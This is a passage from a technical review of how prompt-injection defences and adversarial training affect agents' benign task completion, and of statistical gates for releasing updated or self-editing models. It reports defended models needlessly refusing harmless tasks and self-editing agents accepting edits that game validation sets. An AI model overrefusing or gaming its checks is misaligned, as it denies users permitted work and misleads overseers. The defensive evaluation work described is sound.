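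Li and Zhao also report refusals on 61 harmless technical texts, which they picked from a larger pool to illustrate cases that undefended models handle and defended ones refuse. On Llama-3, SecAlign refused 24.6% of these texts and StruQ 70.5%, while the undefended model refused none, but the selection makes these rates a poor guide to ordinary use. A set of 500 harmless prompts is a fairer test for Meta-SecAlign, which refused 0.2% of them, compared with 0.6% for the undefended Llama-3.1-8B.

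Despite these problems, SecAlign's damage to agents is real. Chen, who led the original work on SecAlign, found it again with colleagues on a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. SecAlign reduced the model's task completion on AgentDojo from 59.8% to 6.2%, even though the tasks contained no attack-like phrases. Defensive training in general may not do this much damage, since researchers have reported much smaller losses with newer methods.

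### Smaller losses in newer methods

The table below lists benign task completion before and after several kinds of defensive training. AgentDyn is a set of 60 longer tasks in which the agent has to change its plans in response to what it reads.

| Defence | Model | Test | Undefended (%) | Defended (%) | Loss (points) | Attacks optimized against this model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecAlign | Llama-3.3-70B | AgentDojo | 59.8 | 6.2 | 53.6 | No |
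| Meta-SecAlign | Llama-3.3-70B | AgentDojo | 59.8 | 84.5 | −24.7 | No |
| Meta-SecAlign | Qwen3.6-27B | AgentDojo | 89.7 | 87.6 | 2.1 | No |
| Meta-SecAlign | Gemma-4-12B | AgentDojo | 84.5 | 77.3 | 7.2 | No |
| Meta-SecAlign | Gemma-4-12B | AgentDyn | 61.7 | 45.6 | 16.1 | No |
| SecPO | Qwen3.6-27B | AgentDojo | 89.7 | 90.7 | −1.0 | No, against Llama-3.1-8B |
| SecPO | Qwen3.6-27B | AgentDyn | 71.7 | 71.7 | 0.0 | No, against Llama-3.1-8B |
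| RAISED | Gemma-4-12B | AgentDojo | 84.5 | 83.5 | 1.0 | No |
| RAISED | Gemma-4-12B | AgentDyn | 61.7 | 60.0 | 1.7 | No |
| AdvSim2Real | Qwen3.5-4B | 150 simulated web tasks | 74.9 | 81.3 | −6.4 | Yes |

The large gain for Meta-SecAlign on Llama-3.3-70B is specific to that model. On three other models, Meta-SecAlign lowered scores by 1 to 2 points. Without the defence, Llama-3.3-70B often failed to produce a usable tool call or repeated the same calls in a loop, and the training fixed this for reasons that Chen and colleagues could not determine. If a release test used this undefended model as its baseline, the defended model could lose almost 25 points and still match it, so the test could miss real harm caused by the defence.

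SecPO reduced Qwen3.6-27B's performance very little. Across nine benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and tool use, the largest drop was 0.9 points, on a set of school mathematics problems. (One of the nine measures completion under attack, so only eight test benign performance.) SecPO also made the model much more robust. Against an attacker who could make up to 800 attempts on each AgentDojo case, the attack success rate was 81.3% for the undefended model, 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% with SecPO. Meta-SecAlign also reduced performance only slightly, and it looked nearly as good as SecPO against fixed attacks, with a success rate of 2.2%, but it gave little protection against this more persistent attacker.

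With images, such a large gain in robustness would normally lower clean accuracy by several points. The trust labels may explain the difference. In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, robustness conflicts with accuracy because the one feature that the attacker can't reverse is only 95% reliable, and a robust classifier has to give up better evidence that the attacker can reverse. An agent's trust labels work like a feature that is always right and that the attacker can't change, and with such a feature the paper's bound no longer forces any loss. This is an inference from one field to another, and it depends on the labels being correct. A label is wrong if, for example, a user pastes an attacker's email into the request.

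Correct labels don't remove the conflict entirely, because untrusted text can contain instructions that the agent should follow. For instance, a website may tell it to enter a code sent to the user's inbox. Dhouib and colleagues describe a user who asked an agent to change a password and finish the job without further help. The undefended model found the verification code and completed the change, but the defended model stopped and asked the user for the code. Training had repeatedly punished the defended model for following directions in tool outputs and rarely rewarded it for following legitimate ones.

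This may be why Meta-SecAlign lowered Gemma-4-12B's task completion by 16.1 points on AgentDyn, where such directions are common. The effect varies as much by benchmark as by model. Meta-SecAlign raised Qwen3.6-27B's completion on the same tasks from 71.7% to 76.7%, and it raised Gemma's score by 10 points on WorkBench, a set of office tasks.

RAISED tries to prevent this kind of loss. A frozen copy of the model invents small tool-use tasks, many of which require it to act on directions from a tool. It solves them and then writes injections for the tool outputs. A second copy, the student, trains on both the clean and the injected versions by minimizing

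$$\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h_i')\big),$$

where $q_i$ is the frozen model's probability distribution for the next word (strictly, the next token) on the *clean* version, and $h_i'$ is the clean or injected text that the student has seen so far. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. The student learns to behave as though the injection were absent, and the clean examples directly penalize any other change in its behaviour.

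With Gemma, this reduced the loss to 1.0 point on AgentDojo and 1.7 points on AgentDyn, averaged over three training runs. The attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 39.5% to 1.0%. However, Dhouib and colleagues tested only fixed attacks. Meta-SecAlign also does well against those, so an adaptive attacker might break RAISED too.

*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to adversarial training in the strict sense. It trained an attacker and a web agent against each other, with a language model simulating the web pages. The attacker earned a reward only when its injection turned a successful run into a failure. Benign completion rose from 74.9% to 81.3%, so adversarial training seems to have improved the agent.

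But 4.4 of those 6.4 points came before the agent encountered any attacks. In the first stage, a third model wrote practice tasks that the agent could solve about half of the time, and training on these tasks alone raised completion to 79.3%. The first round of adversarial training then lowered it by 2.0 points, and two further rounds brought it to 81.3%. Those rounds also included clean practice tasks, so a fair undefended baseline would have needed the same extra practice without the attacks, but Hashmi and colleagues did not train one.

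A language model also judged whether each task was complete, and it probably counted some incomplete tasks as complete. In a real browser, the original agent completed only 25.6% of the same tasks under a strict check of the submitted forms. The first-stage training raised this to 44.4%, so that improvement is real. Hashmi and colleagues did not run the adversarially trained agents in the browser.

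There is therefore little direct evidence on how strict adversarial training affects an agent's performance on benign tasks. In the SecPO experiments, Chen and colleagues trained only Llama-3.1-8B on attacks optimized against the model itself, and they report its benign performance only on tests without tools. Its average over six such tests was 47.5%, compared with 46.9% for the undefended model. An average can hide a drop on one test. When they combined the same optimized attacks with the older DPO loss, the average was 47.1%, but the score on AlpacaEval2, a test of instruction following, was 4.3 points below the undefended model's.

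Google used adversarial training, together with reinforcement learning on attacks, to develop its commercial model Gemini 2.5. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the developers built conversations in which the model uses tools, inserted strong attacks found by an automated system, and added responses that show the right behaviour. They kept these responses as close as possible to what the model would have produced anyway, to limit any loss of quality. Meta-SecAlign and RAISED also keep training responses close to the model's own output, and the Llama-3.3-70B experiments suggest that this matters a great deal.

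Without access to an undefended version, outsiders cannot measure how much adversarial training reduces such models' performance. Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 5 completed 70.0% of AgentDyn tasks, slightly less than the undefended Qwen3.6-27B. Needless refusals were a large part of the reason. GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. These results suggest that Opus 5's defences noticeably reduce its performance, but the models differ in too many other ways to say by how much.

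### How much can 97 tasks show?

One AgentDojo task accounts for about one percentage point, so the losses of 1 to 2 points in the table amount to one or two tasks. A test of this size can still detect large losses. Li and Zhao's 22.7-point loss on Llama-3 has a standard error of about 6 points, even ignoring the pairing of tasks, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The same test cannot show that a loss is small. If a defended agent and its undefended baseline get the same result on each of 97 tasks, the measured loss is zero. But a defence that breaks 3% of all such tasks would still have a 5% chance of breaking none of the 97. The data therefore rule out only losses above about 3 points, and the defended agent could pass a non-inferiority test with a 2-point tolerance only if it scored higher than its baseline.

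Real agents disagree more often than that. If the two agents get different results on 10% of tasks, the test adds 5.3 points to the measured loss. Under Hong and colleagues' sample-size formula, a defence with no true loss would then need about 1,500 tasks for an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point tolerance, or about 250 with a 5-point tolerance. AgentDyn is even smaller, with 60 tasks. Repeated training runs do not solve this problem, because they measure how much training varies, not how well the tasks represent real use.

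### Why single-turn tests mislead

A gate based only on tests that consist of one question and one answer can miss a large loss in an agent's performance. Developers may still want to use these tests because they are cheaper and can be much larger. On Llama-3.3-70B, SecAlign lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 4.0 points on a set of difficult science questions. A gate with a 5-point tolerance on either test would have accepted the model, even though it had lost 53.6 points on AgentDojo. The knowledge tests did not reveal the problem because the model failed when a user's request came after a long list of other instructions, and those tests don't include such prompts.

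Even a single-turn test that resembles the agent's work can understate the loss, because errors compound. If a task has $n$ steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the agent completes the task with probability $p^n$. The table shows what happens when a defence lowers the reliability of each step from 99% to 98%:

| Steps | Completion at 99% per step | Completion at 98% per step | Loss (points) |
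|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 1 |
| 5 | 95% | 90% | 5 |
| 20 | 82% | 67% | 15 |
| 50 | 61% | 36% | 24 |

A release test that checks single steps with a tolerance of 1 point would therefore allow a loss of 15 points on 20-step tasks. Keeping that loss within 2 points would require a tolerance of about 0.12 points per step. If the two models disagreed on 1% of steps, a test that precise would need roughly 41,000 examples.

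Real agents can often notice a mistake and try again, which makes them more reliable than this formula predicts. Retrying helps less if the same thing goes wrong each time. Li and Zhao's SecAlign version of Llama-3 refused 47.4% of tasks at the first step. If every new attempt had the same independent chance of refusal, fewer than one task in a thousand would end in ten refusals in a row. But 36.1% of tasks ran out of steps, which suggests that the model kept failing on the same tasks.

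Because recovery varies so much, two defences can rank differently on a single step than on a whole task. On Llama-3, StruQ produced a valid first action in 22.7% of tasks and SecAlign in 52.6%, but StruQ completed 80.4% of tasks and SecAlign 63.9%. A release test for an agent should therefore measure complete tasks, about as long as those the agent will face in use.

The effect of adversarial training depends on the kind of task as well as the length. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) adversarially trained a filter that deletes suspicious sentences before the agent reads them. Training on a larger share of adversarial examples made the filter more robust, but also made it delete more harmless text that the agent needed. On banking and messaging tasks, adversarial training considerably reduced successful attacks with little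 or no loss of benign completion. On GitHub tasks, it lowered completion steeply and prevented few additional attacks. A developer whose agent works in several such areas would need to test each area separately, with enough tasks in each.

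## What happens when the same gate is used again and again?

The 5% error rate of a non-inferiority test applies to one frozen candidate and one set of fresh examples. In practice, a developer may train dozens of candidates, pick the best, and repeat this a month later when someone finds a new attack. A gate that works well once can let through bad models when it is reused, because one candidate scores well by chance, because small permitted losses add up, or because every use adds another chance of error. Studies of these problems use other kinds of update, so applying their results to adversarial training is an inference.

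### Picking the best of many candidates

Zhang and colleagues simulated a developer who runs many candidates through the same gate and releases any one that passes. Every candidate lost 2.05 points and the tolerance was 2 points, so every release was a mistake. The gate used a valid non-inferiority test on 2,048 examples. With 100 candidates, a harmful model passed in 97.5% of trials.

The test worked correctly. The 97.5% result implies that each candidate had about a 3.6% chance of passing, which is within the permitted 5%, but at least one of a hundred candidates will almost always pass at that rate. The simulated candidates passed or failed independently. Real candidates from similar training runs tend to pass or fail together, so the problem is probably less severe in practice.

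One remedy is to divide the 5% error rate by the number of candidates, which reduced harmful releases to 3.0%. A developer can also choose one candidate on separate development data and test only that one. A third option is to test the candidates in an order fixed in advance, each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. Any candidate that passed before then can be released. The chance of passing a harmful model is still at most 5%, because no harmful model can pass unless the first harmful one in the order does.

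Dividing the error rate among candidates requires a lot more data. In the worked example, with a true loss of 1.5 points and a tolerance of 2, the developer needed about 16,000 images for an 80% chance of passing. With 100 candidates, that rises to about 44,000.

A fixed order would suit adversarial training well, though this is an inference from the theorem and Zhang and colleagues did not try it. Suppose a developer has trained TRADES models with several values of $\beta$, the weight on robustness. Clean accuracy usually falls as $\beta$ rises, so the developer could test the model with the smallest value first and work upwards until one fails. The last model to pass would usually be the most robust of those with an acceptable loss of clean accuracy, and the developer would not need to divide the error rate among the tests.

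### Choosing and testing on the same data

If labelled data are scarce, setting some aside for choosing a candidate leaves less for testing it. *BRIDGE*, published in October 2026, describes a gate that uses all the data for both purposes but never judges a candidate on the examples that selected it. This is called cross-fitting. In the standard setting, the gate works as follows:

1. Split 1,800 labelled examples into three equal parts.
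2. Choose the best candidate on two parts and compare it with the current model on the third. Repeat this until each part has served once as the test.
3. Pool the three comparisons and resample them at random 20,000 times, which shows how much the measured gain could vary by chance. This is called a bootstrap.
4. Accept the update if 95% of the resamples show a gain above a margin of 0.5 points.
5. Choose the final candidate again, this time on all 1,800 examples.

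The experiments covered 76 real datasets and clinical tasks, plus 1,400 synthetic tasks. By default, the candidates for a two-class task were 173 combinations of decision thresholds and mixtures of small models. A naive rule accepted the best candidate whenever it scored higher than the current model on the selection data. An accepted update counted as a false improvement if it did no better than the current model on separate data.

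Across five collections of tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates that the naive rule accepted were false improvements, compared with at most 1.7% for the new gate. The naive rule did worst on small gains. When the measured gain was half a point or less, 38% to 64% of the updates it accepted were false improvements, but that share was at most 4% when the gain was above 2 points.

Cross-fitting was not the main reason for the improvement. The study also switched each part of the gate on and off:

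| Parts of the gate in use | False improvements, 11 new datasets (%) | False improvements, 11 other two-class datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (naive rule) | 19.1 | 27.7 |
| Cross-fitting only | 10.8 | 19.0 |
| Margin only | 10.2 | 16.7 |
| Bootstrap lower bound only | 7.0 | 13.7 |
| Lower bound and margin | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| All three | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Most of the benefit came from a cautious bound and a margin. On the first group of datasets, the further gain from cross-fitting was not statistically significant. Cross-fitting seems to matter more in a larger search. When the number of candidates was increased to 11,249, false improvements on the second group rose to 9.2% without cross-fitting and 3.4% with it.

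The new gate also rejects many good updates. Per 100 decisions on the 11 new datasets, the naive rule accepted 59.5 updates that truly gained more than half a point, and the new gate accepted 24.9. Rules that set aside a third or half of the data for testing kept false improvements almost as rare as the new gate did, but accepted only 13 to 16 such updates per 100 decisions.

This gate requires the score to improve, so a developer would have to change it for adversarial training, for example by replacing the required gain of 0.5 points with a permitted loss of 2 points. Cross-fitting would add little computation because it needs only the predictions of models the developer has already trained. But the experiments used only small models on tabular data. The candidate chosen in the last step may also differ from the ones the gate judged, so the bootstrap bound is a decision score and not a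 guarantee about the released model. The study leaves a bound for a whole series of updates to future work.

### Losses that add up

If the gate allows each update to lose 1 point of clean accuracy against its predecessor, ten updates could lose 10 points in total. Medical statisticians call the same problem in drug trials bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved.

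More test data will not prevent a slow decline in accuracy over repeated updates. If an update truly loses half a point and the tolerance is 1 point, a perfect test would correctly pass it under the rule. A larger test set makes the decline more certain, because fewer of these updates fail by chance.

Comparing every update with the original model prevents accuracy from falling more than 1 point below the original's, but it doesn't limit the drop from one version to the next. Suppose the original is 90% accurate and later versions reach 95%. An update with 89% accuracy would still pass, although users would see accuracy fall by 6 points.

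Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, tested both approaches in simulations of a diagnostic classifier. They measured its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it lost no more than 5 points on either measure and improved on at least one.

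They compared two simple policies with two that control errors:

- Reset tests each update against the last approved model, with a 5% error rate.
- Baseline tests each update against the first model, also with a 5% error rate.
- BAC (bad approval count) tests each update against every model approved so far. It keeps the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window of 15 time points below 0.2.
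- BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) is similar, but allows more errors after an update has proved better than the previous best. The developer therefore earns more chances by making real progress.

In one simulation, each model the developer proposed was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each proposal was acceptable by itself, but after two of them both measures were 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 time points, then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten. The table shows the sensitivity of the final model, averaged over 50 runs. Specificity was nearly the same.

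| Policy | Gradual decline (%) | Improvement, then swings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 |
| Reset | 71.5 | 80.1 |
| Baseline | 77.9 | 74.9 |
| BAC | 77.8 | 79.9 |
| BABR | 77.7 | 79.9 |

Each simple policy failed in one of the simulations. Reset lost about 7 points through bio-creep, and Baseline approved 43 models on average in the second simulation and followed many of the downward swings. The two error-controlling policies did well in both simulations.

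But BABR and BAC were slower than Reset to approve good updates. When every proposal was 4 points better than the current model on both measures, average sensitivity over the whole run was 77.1% with Reset, 75.7% with BABR and 75.3% with BAC.

In adversarial training, the choice of reference model raises the same problem. Suppose that each new round of attacks and retraining lowers clean accuracy by 0.8 points, while an undefended model trained on the same data stays at 95%. A gate that allows a 1-point drop from the incumbent could pass five rounds in a row, leaving clean accuracy at 91%. The second round would fail if the gate applied the same tolerance to the undefended model instead.

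An advantage of training a new undefended baseline for each round, instead of keeping the original, is that the defended model also has to improve if better data raise the baseline to 97%. But if bad data make both models worse, this comparison will not show the decline. A developer could add a second comparison with every earlier release, as BAC does. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead fixing a cumulative tolerance and letting each release use up part of it.

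Robust accuracy can fall gradually in the same way. A model that has learned to resist the newest attack may have become slightly weaker against older ones. The gate should therefore test every new version against all the old attacks as well as the newest.

Applying the gate too often is also a risk. The web agent in the AdvSim2Real experiments lost 2.0 points of task completion in its first round of adversarial training, then gained 4.0 over the next two. If a gate with a 1-point tolerance had compared each round with the one before, training would have stopped after the first round. Testing the versions that a developer wants to release makes more sense than testing every intermediate round.

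### Errors that add up

Even with a good reference model, every test has some chance of passing a model it should reject. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, give the basic formula. If each of $G$ unacceptable updates independently passes with probability $\eta$, the chance of at least one bad approval is

$$1-(1-\eta)^G.$$

The chance that a gate passes at least one of twenty unacceptable updates is 64%, if it wrongly passes each one with a probability of 5% and its errors are independent. This is a worst case, since most developers don't propose only unacceptable updates. If only five of the twenty are unacceptable, the chance is 23%.

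A developer can control this risk with an error budget, which is a limit on the chance of ever approving a bad update. If the developer knows that there will be twenty updates, each can have a twentieth of the budget. If the number is unknown, the shares have to shrink quickly enough for their sum to stay within the budget. With a total budget $\delta$, one suitable rule gives update number $r$ the share

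$$\delta_r = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 r^2}.$$

Sun and colleagues use this rule for all but a small part of the budget, which they reserve for checking the reference. Balachandran also shows that DISCERN, which labels only disagreements, can spread one budget over an unlimited series of updates.

The next table applies these budgets to the worked example, with a true loss of 1.5 points, a tolerance of 2 points and an 80% chance of passing. The total budget is 5%.

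| Rule | Error rate for this update | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| No budget, every update | 5% | 16,000 |
| Equal shares, each of 20 updates | 0.25% | 34,000 |
| Shrinking shares, 1st update | 3.0% | 19,000 |
| Shrinking shares, 10th update | 0.030% | 47,000 |
| Shrinking shares, 20th update | 0.008% | 55,000 |

The tenth update gets only a hundredth of the first one's share of the error budget but needs only about two and a half times as many images, so the method is practical if the developer can keep collecting data. In adversarial training, each round uses only one share, even if the gate tests both clean and robust accuracy, because the model has to pass both tests. The shares do not have to shrink by this formula. A developer could also reserve part of the budget for urgent defences against new attacks, but has to fix the rule for dividing the budget beforehand.

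BAC instead recovers the error rate spent on a test once that test leaves the 15-point window, so later tests do not keep getting stricter. But its guarantee covers only one window at a time. Over 150 time points, the expected number of bad approvals could reach about two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their policies cannot control errors indefinitely without approving far fewer good updates. They suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

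### Reusing one test set

These calculations assume a new test set for every update. Sun and colleagues can simulate as much new data as they like, but a developer who tests image classifiers has to find and label new photographs. Reusing the old ones would be cheaper.

A developer who reuses the same gate can gradually learn which models do well on its test set, even if the gate reports only "pass" or "fail". *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) accounts for this by counting every update the developer might have proposed. There is only one possible first update, but there are two possible second updates, depending on whether the first passed, and four possible third updates. Ten rounds give 1,023 possible updates in total, and the simplest safe rule divides the error budget equally among them.

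Although each test is allowed an error rate of only 0.005%, the developer in the worked example would need about 58,000 images for all ten rounds together. Ten separate test sets that split the same total error rate equally would need about 30,000 images each, or 300,000 in total. Reuse takes far fewer images here, provided that the developer sees nothing except the pass or fail result. Someone who looks at the exact scores or the misclassified images can react to each test in far more than two ways, and the calculation no longer holds.

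Dividing the budget equally also wastes much of it on updates that nobody ever proposes. The 2022 paper instead passes an approved update's share on to later tests, and it takes into account that successive versions of a model tend to make similar predictions. In its experiments, these methods approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods did, while still controlling the error rate.

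A reused test set may also miss new kinds of failure. Sun and colleagues compared their own method, which uses fresh simulated data, with a fixed benchmark for an AI system that decides whether two drug products are equivalent. They did 20 runs of ten updates each. The fixed benchmark let through a version with too high a false-positive rate in 20% of the runs, and their method never did. The harmful updates failed in situations that the benchmark did not include. In a second example, the benchmark happened to cover the relevant situations and let through no harmful version. A fixed set of attacks used to test adversarial training would have the same weakness.

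### When the population changes

Error budgets also assume that a model that is better today will still be better tomorrow. Feng and colleagues tested BAC in a simulation where this was false. The proposed models were worse than the current one on average, but better at certain times. BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original model left unchanged. The size of this gap depends on where in the cycle the simulation stopped. Averaged over the whole run, BAC's sensitivity was only 2.5 points lower than if the model had never been updated.

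Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposes to learn the approval policy itself. The method runs several policies side by side, from very cautious to very permissive, and gives more weight to those that have done well recently. After each period, it updates the weight $w_j$ of policy $j$ by

$$w_j \leftarrow \frac{w_j\,e^{-\lambda L_j}}{\sum_i w_i\,e^{-\lambda L_i}},$$

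where $L_j$ is the average loss of that policy's model on newly labelled data and $\lambda$ controls how quickly the weights change. With $\lambda = 1.6$, about the value in Feng's simulations, a policy with a loss of 0.3 would fall to about 4% of the weight of a policy with a loss of 0.1 after ten periods, if both started equal.

The system can also abstain, for example by leaving a case to a doctor, at a fixed loss of $\delta$ per case. Feng proves that the average loss stays below $\delta + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a chosen margin, if the population changes only by a limited amount between periods. The guarantee is fairly loose. In the simulations, $\epsilon$ was 60% of $\delta$, so the average loss could be up to 60% higher than if the system had abstained on every case.

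In practice, the method did better than this. With twelve policies to choose from, it matched or beat the best of four fixed policies in all four simulations, although the best fixed policy varied between simulations. On two real datasets, it was close to the best policy but not better. When the task was to predict deaths in intensive care over about ten years, approving every new model blindly gave an average loss of 0.075, compared with about 0.08 for the learned policy. When the task was to predict star ratings from Yelp reviews, repeated significance tests did slightly better than the learned policy.

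In one simulation, which resembles an adaptive attacker, the population changed every time a policy based on repeated tests approved a new model, so each approved model soon did badly. Repeated tests performed poorly, while the learned policy abstained more often and kept its losses down. A similar policy might help a developer whose attackers respond to each new defence, but Feng did not test it with adversarial training. A new attack can also suddenly make a defended model fail on most attacked inputs. If attacks are common, the change could be larger than the guarantee allows.

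## Can a gate certify the updates of an agent that changes itself?

Some agents improve by editing themselves. After a batch of tasks, a language model reviews what went wrong and proposes a change to the agent's instructions, its memory of past cases, its tools or the order of its steps. Changes to the model's weights are rarer. A gate compares the edited agent with the current one and accepts or rejects the edit. The next edit builds on whichever version is kept, so accepting one bad edit can affect all later versions.

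The usual gate is greedy, meaning it accepts any edit that raises the score on a validation set. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, show how this can go wrong with an agent that writes programs. One edit told the agent to stop once its program would pass the first example in the problem statement. On 40 validation problems, the edited agent did better on four and worse on two. Its average score rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the greedy gate accepted the edit. On 300 other problems, the score fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. One of these problems was to find how many days off a Martian year of a given length could contain. The edited agent's program ignored the days left over after the last full week, an error that didn't affect the first example because it had no leftover days.

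Reusing the validation set makes this worse. When Gao and colleagues used the same 20 questions to write edits and to test them, the validation score rose by 24.4 points, but after ten rounds the score on other questions was 2.2 points lower than at the start. One accepted edit stored the answer to a validation question about a Lady Gaga album, and the agent then got that question right. But the word "album" also brought up this memory for a question about a Korean band, and the agent made room for it by dropping the passage it needed to answer. On the test set, 13 answers got worse and none improved.

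### Five designs

Researchers have proposed several gates that require stronger evidence. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are rarely possible for a trained model, so the Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) accepts statistical evidence instead. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on the SGM in an architecture called SEA. "Anytime-valid" means that the error rate holds however often someone checks the results. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for edits to an agent's skill document, which sets out the agent's working procedures. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets separate requirements for what an update should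 improve and what it must not damage. Gao and colleagues call their gate TRUST.

| Design | An update passes if the data show | Error the gate limits | Main assumption | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGM | A higher score than the current version's | Chance of ever accepting an update that does not improve the score | Valid new samples for each test, and an agent that cannot alter the test | Solver settings, simulations, one image classifier |
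| SEA | No loss beyond a tolerance, after a correction for changed conditions | Chance of ever accepting a bad update, though without a proof for the whole system | A known limit on how much an edit changes the agent's conditions | Live software tasks, but without this gate |
| SAGE | Reliably more new successes than new failures | Chance of a wrong acceptance in a single comparison | Every answer is simply right or wrong | Skill documents, five benchmarks |
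| Evidence-governed adoption | A gain on one measure and limited losses on others | Chance of ever accepting an update that breaks these rules | Fresh data and a valid reference way of scoring | Simulation only |
| TRUST | No loss as large as the tolerance | Expected share of accepted updates with such a loss | Reused test data add only a limited bias | Prompts, memory and workflows, three benchmarks |

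None of the five evaluations included an adversarially trained update. The SGM's image classifier test comes closest because its updates changed the weights, but it used ordinary training at lower learning rates. The claim that any of these gates would work for adversarial training is therefore an inference.

### One comparison or a whole lifetime

SAGE runs the old and new skill documents on the same validation items. It counts the items that only the new version solves (wins) and those that only the old version solves (regressions), then applies an exact form of McNemar's test. Eight wins and no regressions pass at the 5% level, because eight fair coin tosses would all land heads only 0.4% of the time. Five wins and three regressions fail, because at least five of eight tosses would land heads 36% of the time. A developer can also give regressions more weight. If each regression counts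 as much as two wins, the test requires evidence that more than two thirds of the items whose results change are wins. A separate cap limits the share of previously solved items that an edit may break.

Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with a greedy gate on five benchmarks with four language models. SAGE had the higher final score in all 20 combinations, by 8.7 points on average. Counting wins and regressions separately accounted for 6.2 points of this, and the significance test for the other 2.5. With one model on a mathematics benchmark, accepted edits broke 36.5% of solved items under the greedy gate and none under SAGE. SAGE limits such breakage directly, so the final scores are better evidence that it helps. Wang and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between runs.

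SAGE controls the error of each comparison but not of the whole series, because the agent reuses its validation set at every step. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this.

The SGM is much stricter. It limits the chance that the agent will *ever* accept an update that does not improve its score. Each test gets a smaller share of a total error budget $\delta$ than the one before, such as $\delta/[k(k+1)]$ for test number $k$. With a total budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5% and the tenth gets 0.045%.

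Wu and colleagues demonstrated the gate on a classifier for 100 ImageNet classes. In the first round, continuing training at a lower learning rate raised accuracy by 11.9 points on 25,000 randomly drawn confirmation images, and the gate accepted the new weights. A second candidate, trained from those weights, had gained 0.4 points on the development data. On a new draw of 25,000 images, it corrected 401 of its parent's errors but made 405 new ones, so the gate rejected it. This shows that the procedure can run from start to finish, but two decisions are too few to measure an error rate.

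A strict lifetime limit also makes good updates hard to accept. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, an update had a true gain of 10 points, every observation was a clear win or loss, and the gate could use at most 512 observations. The update had a 29% chance of passing at the 5% level, but only a 4.6% chance at the level allowed for the tenth test. Even the best possible test at that level would pass it less than 15% of the time. Wu and colleagues also prove that if every test can gather only limited evidence, an agent with a fixed lifetime budget will accept only finitely many updates, however many good ones it proposes.

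SEA keeps a lifetime budget but allows a small loss. It also corrects for the possibility that an edit changes the conditions in which the agent works. An agent that starts to use a different tool, for example, will see different data afterwards. The gate accepts an edit if

$$L - c\,W \ge -\tau,$$

where $L$ is the lower confidence bound on the gain, $W$ is the distance between the two versions' score distributions, $c$ is the assumed sensitivity to such changes, and $\tau$ is the tolerance. Suppose $L$ is −0.5 points, $W$ is 3 points and $c$ is 0.2. The left side is then −1.1, so the edit fails a 1-point tolerance that it would have passed without the correction.

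But a developer rarely knows $c$. Sengupta cites published proofs for the separate parts of the system but does not prove that the combination is safe. This gate was also too slow for the live tests on software tasks, so Sengupta left it out. The reported gains of four and five solved tasks out of 52 are therefore not evidence that the gate works.

### A gain on one measure and a limited loss on others

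SAGE and the SGM accept only improvements, so if the score is clean accuracy, they will reject nearly every adversarially trained model. A developer could instead use a score that mixes clean and attacked inputs in the proportions expected in use, as the break-even formula does. But that score sets no separate limit on clean loss, so a large enough gain under attack could outweigh any amount of harm to ordinary users.

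Evidence-governed adoption keeps the two apart. Before the test, the developer lists primary measures, which the update should improve, and protected measures, which it must not damage much. An update passes only if

- the lower confidence bound shows a gain of at least a set size on one or more primary measures;
- the lower confidence bound rules out a loss beyond the tolerance on every protected measure;
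- it passes all mandatory checks, such as a list of permitted tools.

No gain in the score can make up for a failed mandatory check.

A gate for a security update would take this form, although Lonkar does not discuss adversarial training. For an image classifier, the primary measure would be robust accuracy, and the protected measures would be overall clean accuracy and the accuracy of each important class. For an agent, the primary measure could be the share of attacked tasks that it completes without obeying the attacker, and the protected measures would be benign completion and the share of harmless requests it accepts. Robustness should be the only primary measure, because if the developer also listed speed as one, a faster model with no extra robustness could pass.

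Lonkar compares the primary measures with the current version and the protected measures with a fixed reference model. The fixed reference prevents small permitted losses from adding up. Any new reference has to pass a "bridge test" against the old one, with a separate tolerance. If the tolerance for updates is 2 points and each of three reference changes may lose half a point, the agent can end up at most 3.5 points below the original reference.

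The design also accounts for a biased evaluator. Agents often need a language model to judge their work, and an update may change the agent's style in a way that raises the judge's scores without improving the work. To estimate this bias, the developer scores a separate sample twice, once with the usual judge and once with a more reliable method, such as careful human review. The gate subtracts the largest plausible bias from the measured gain. If the judge's scores show a gain of at least 4 points but may favour the new version by up to 3, the gate counts a gain of 1.

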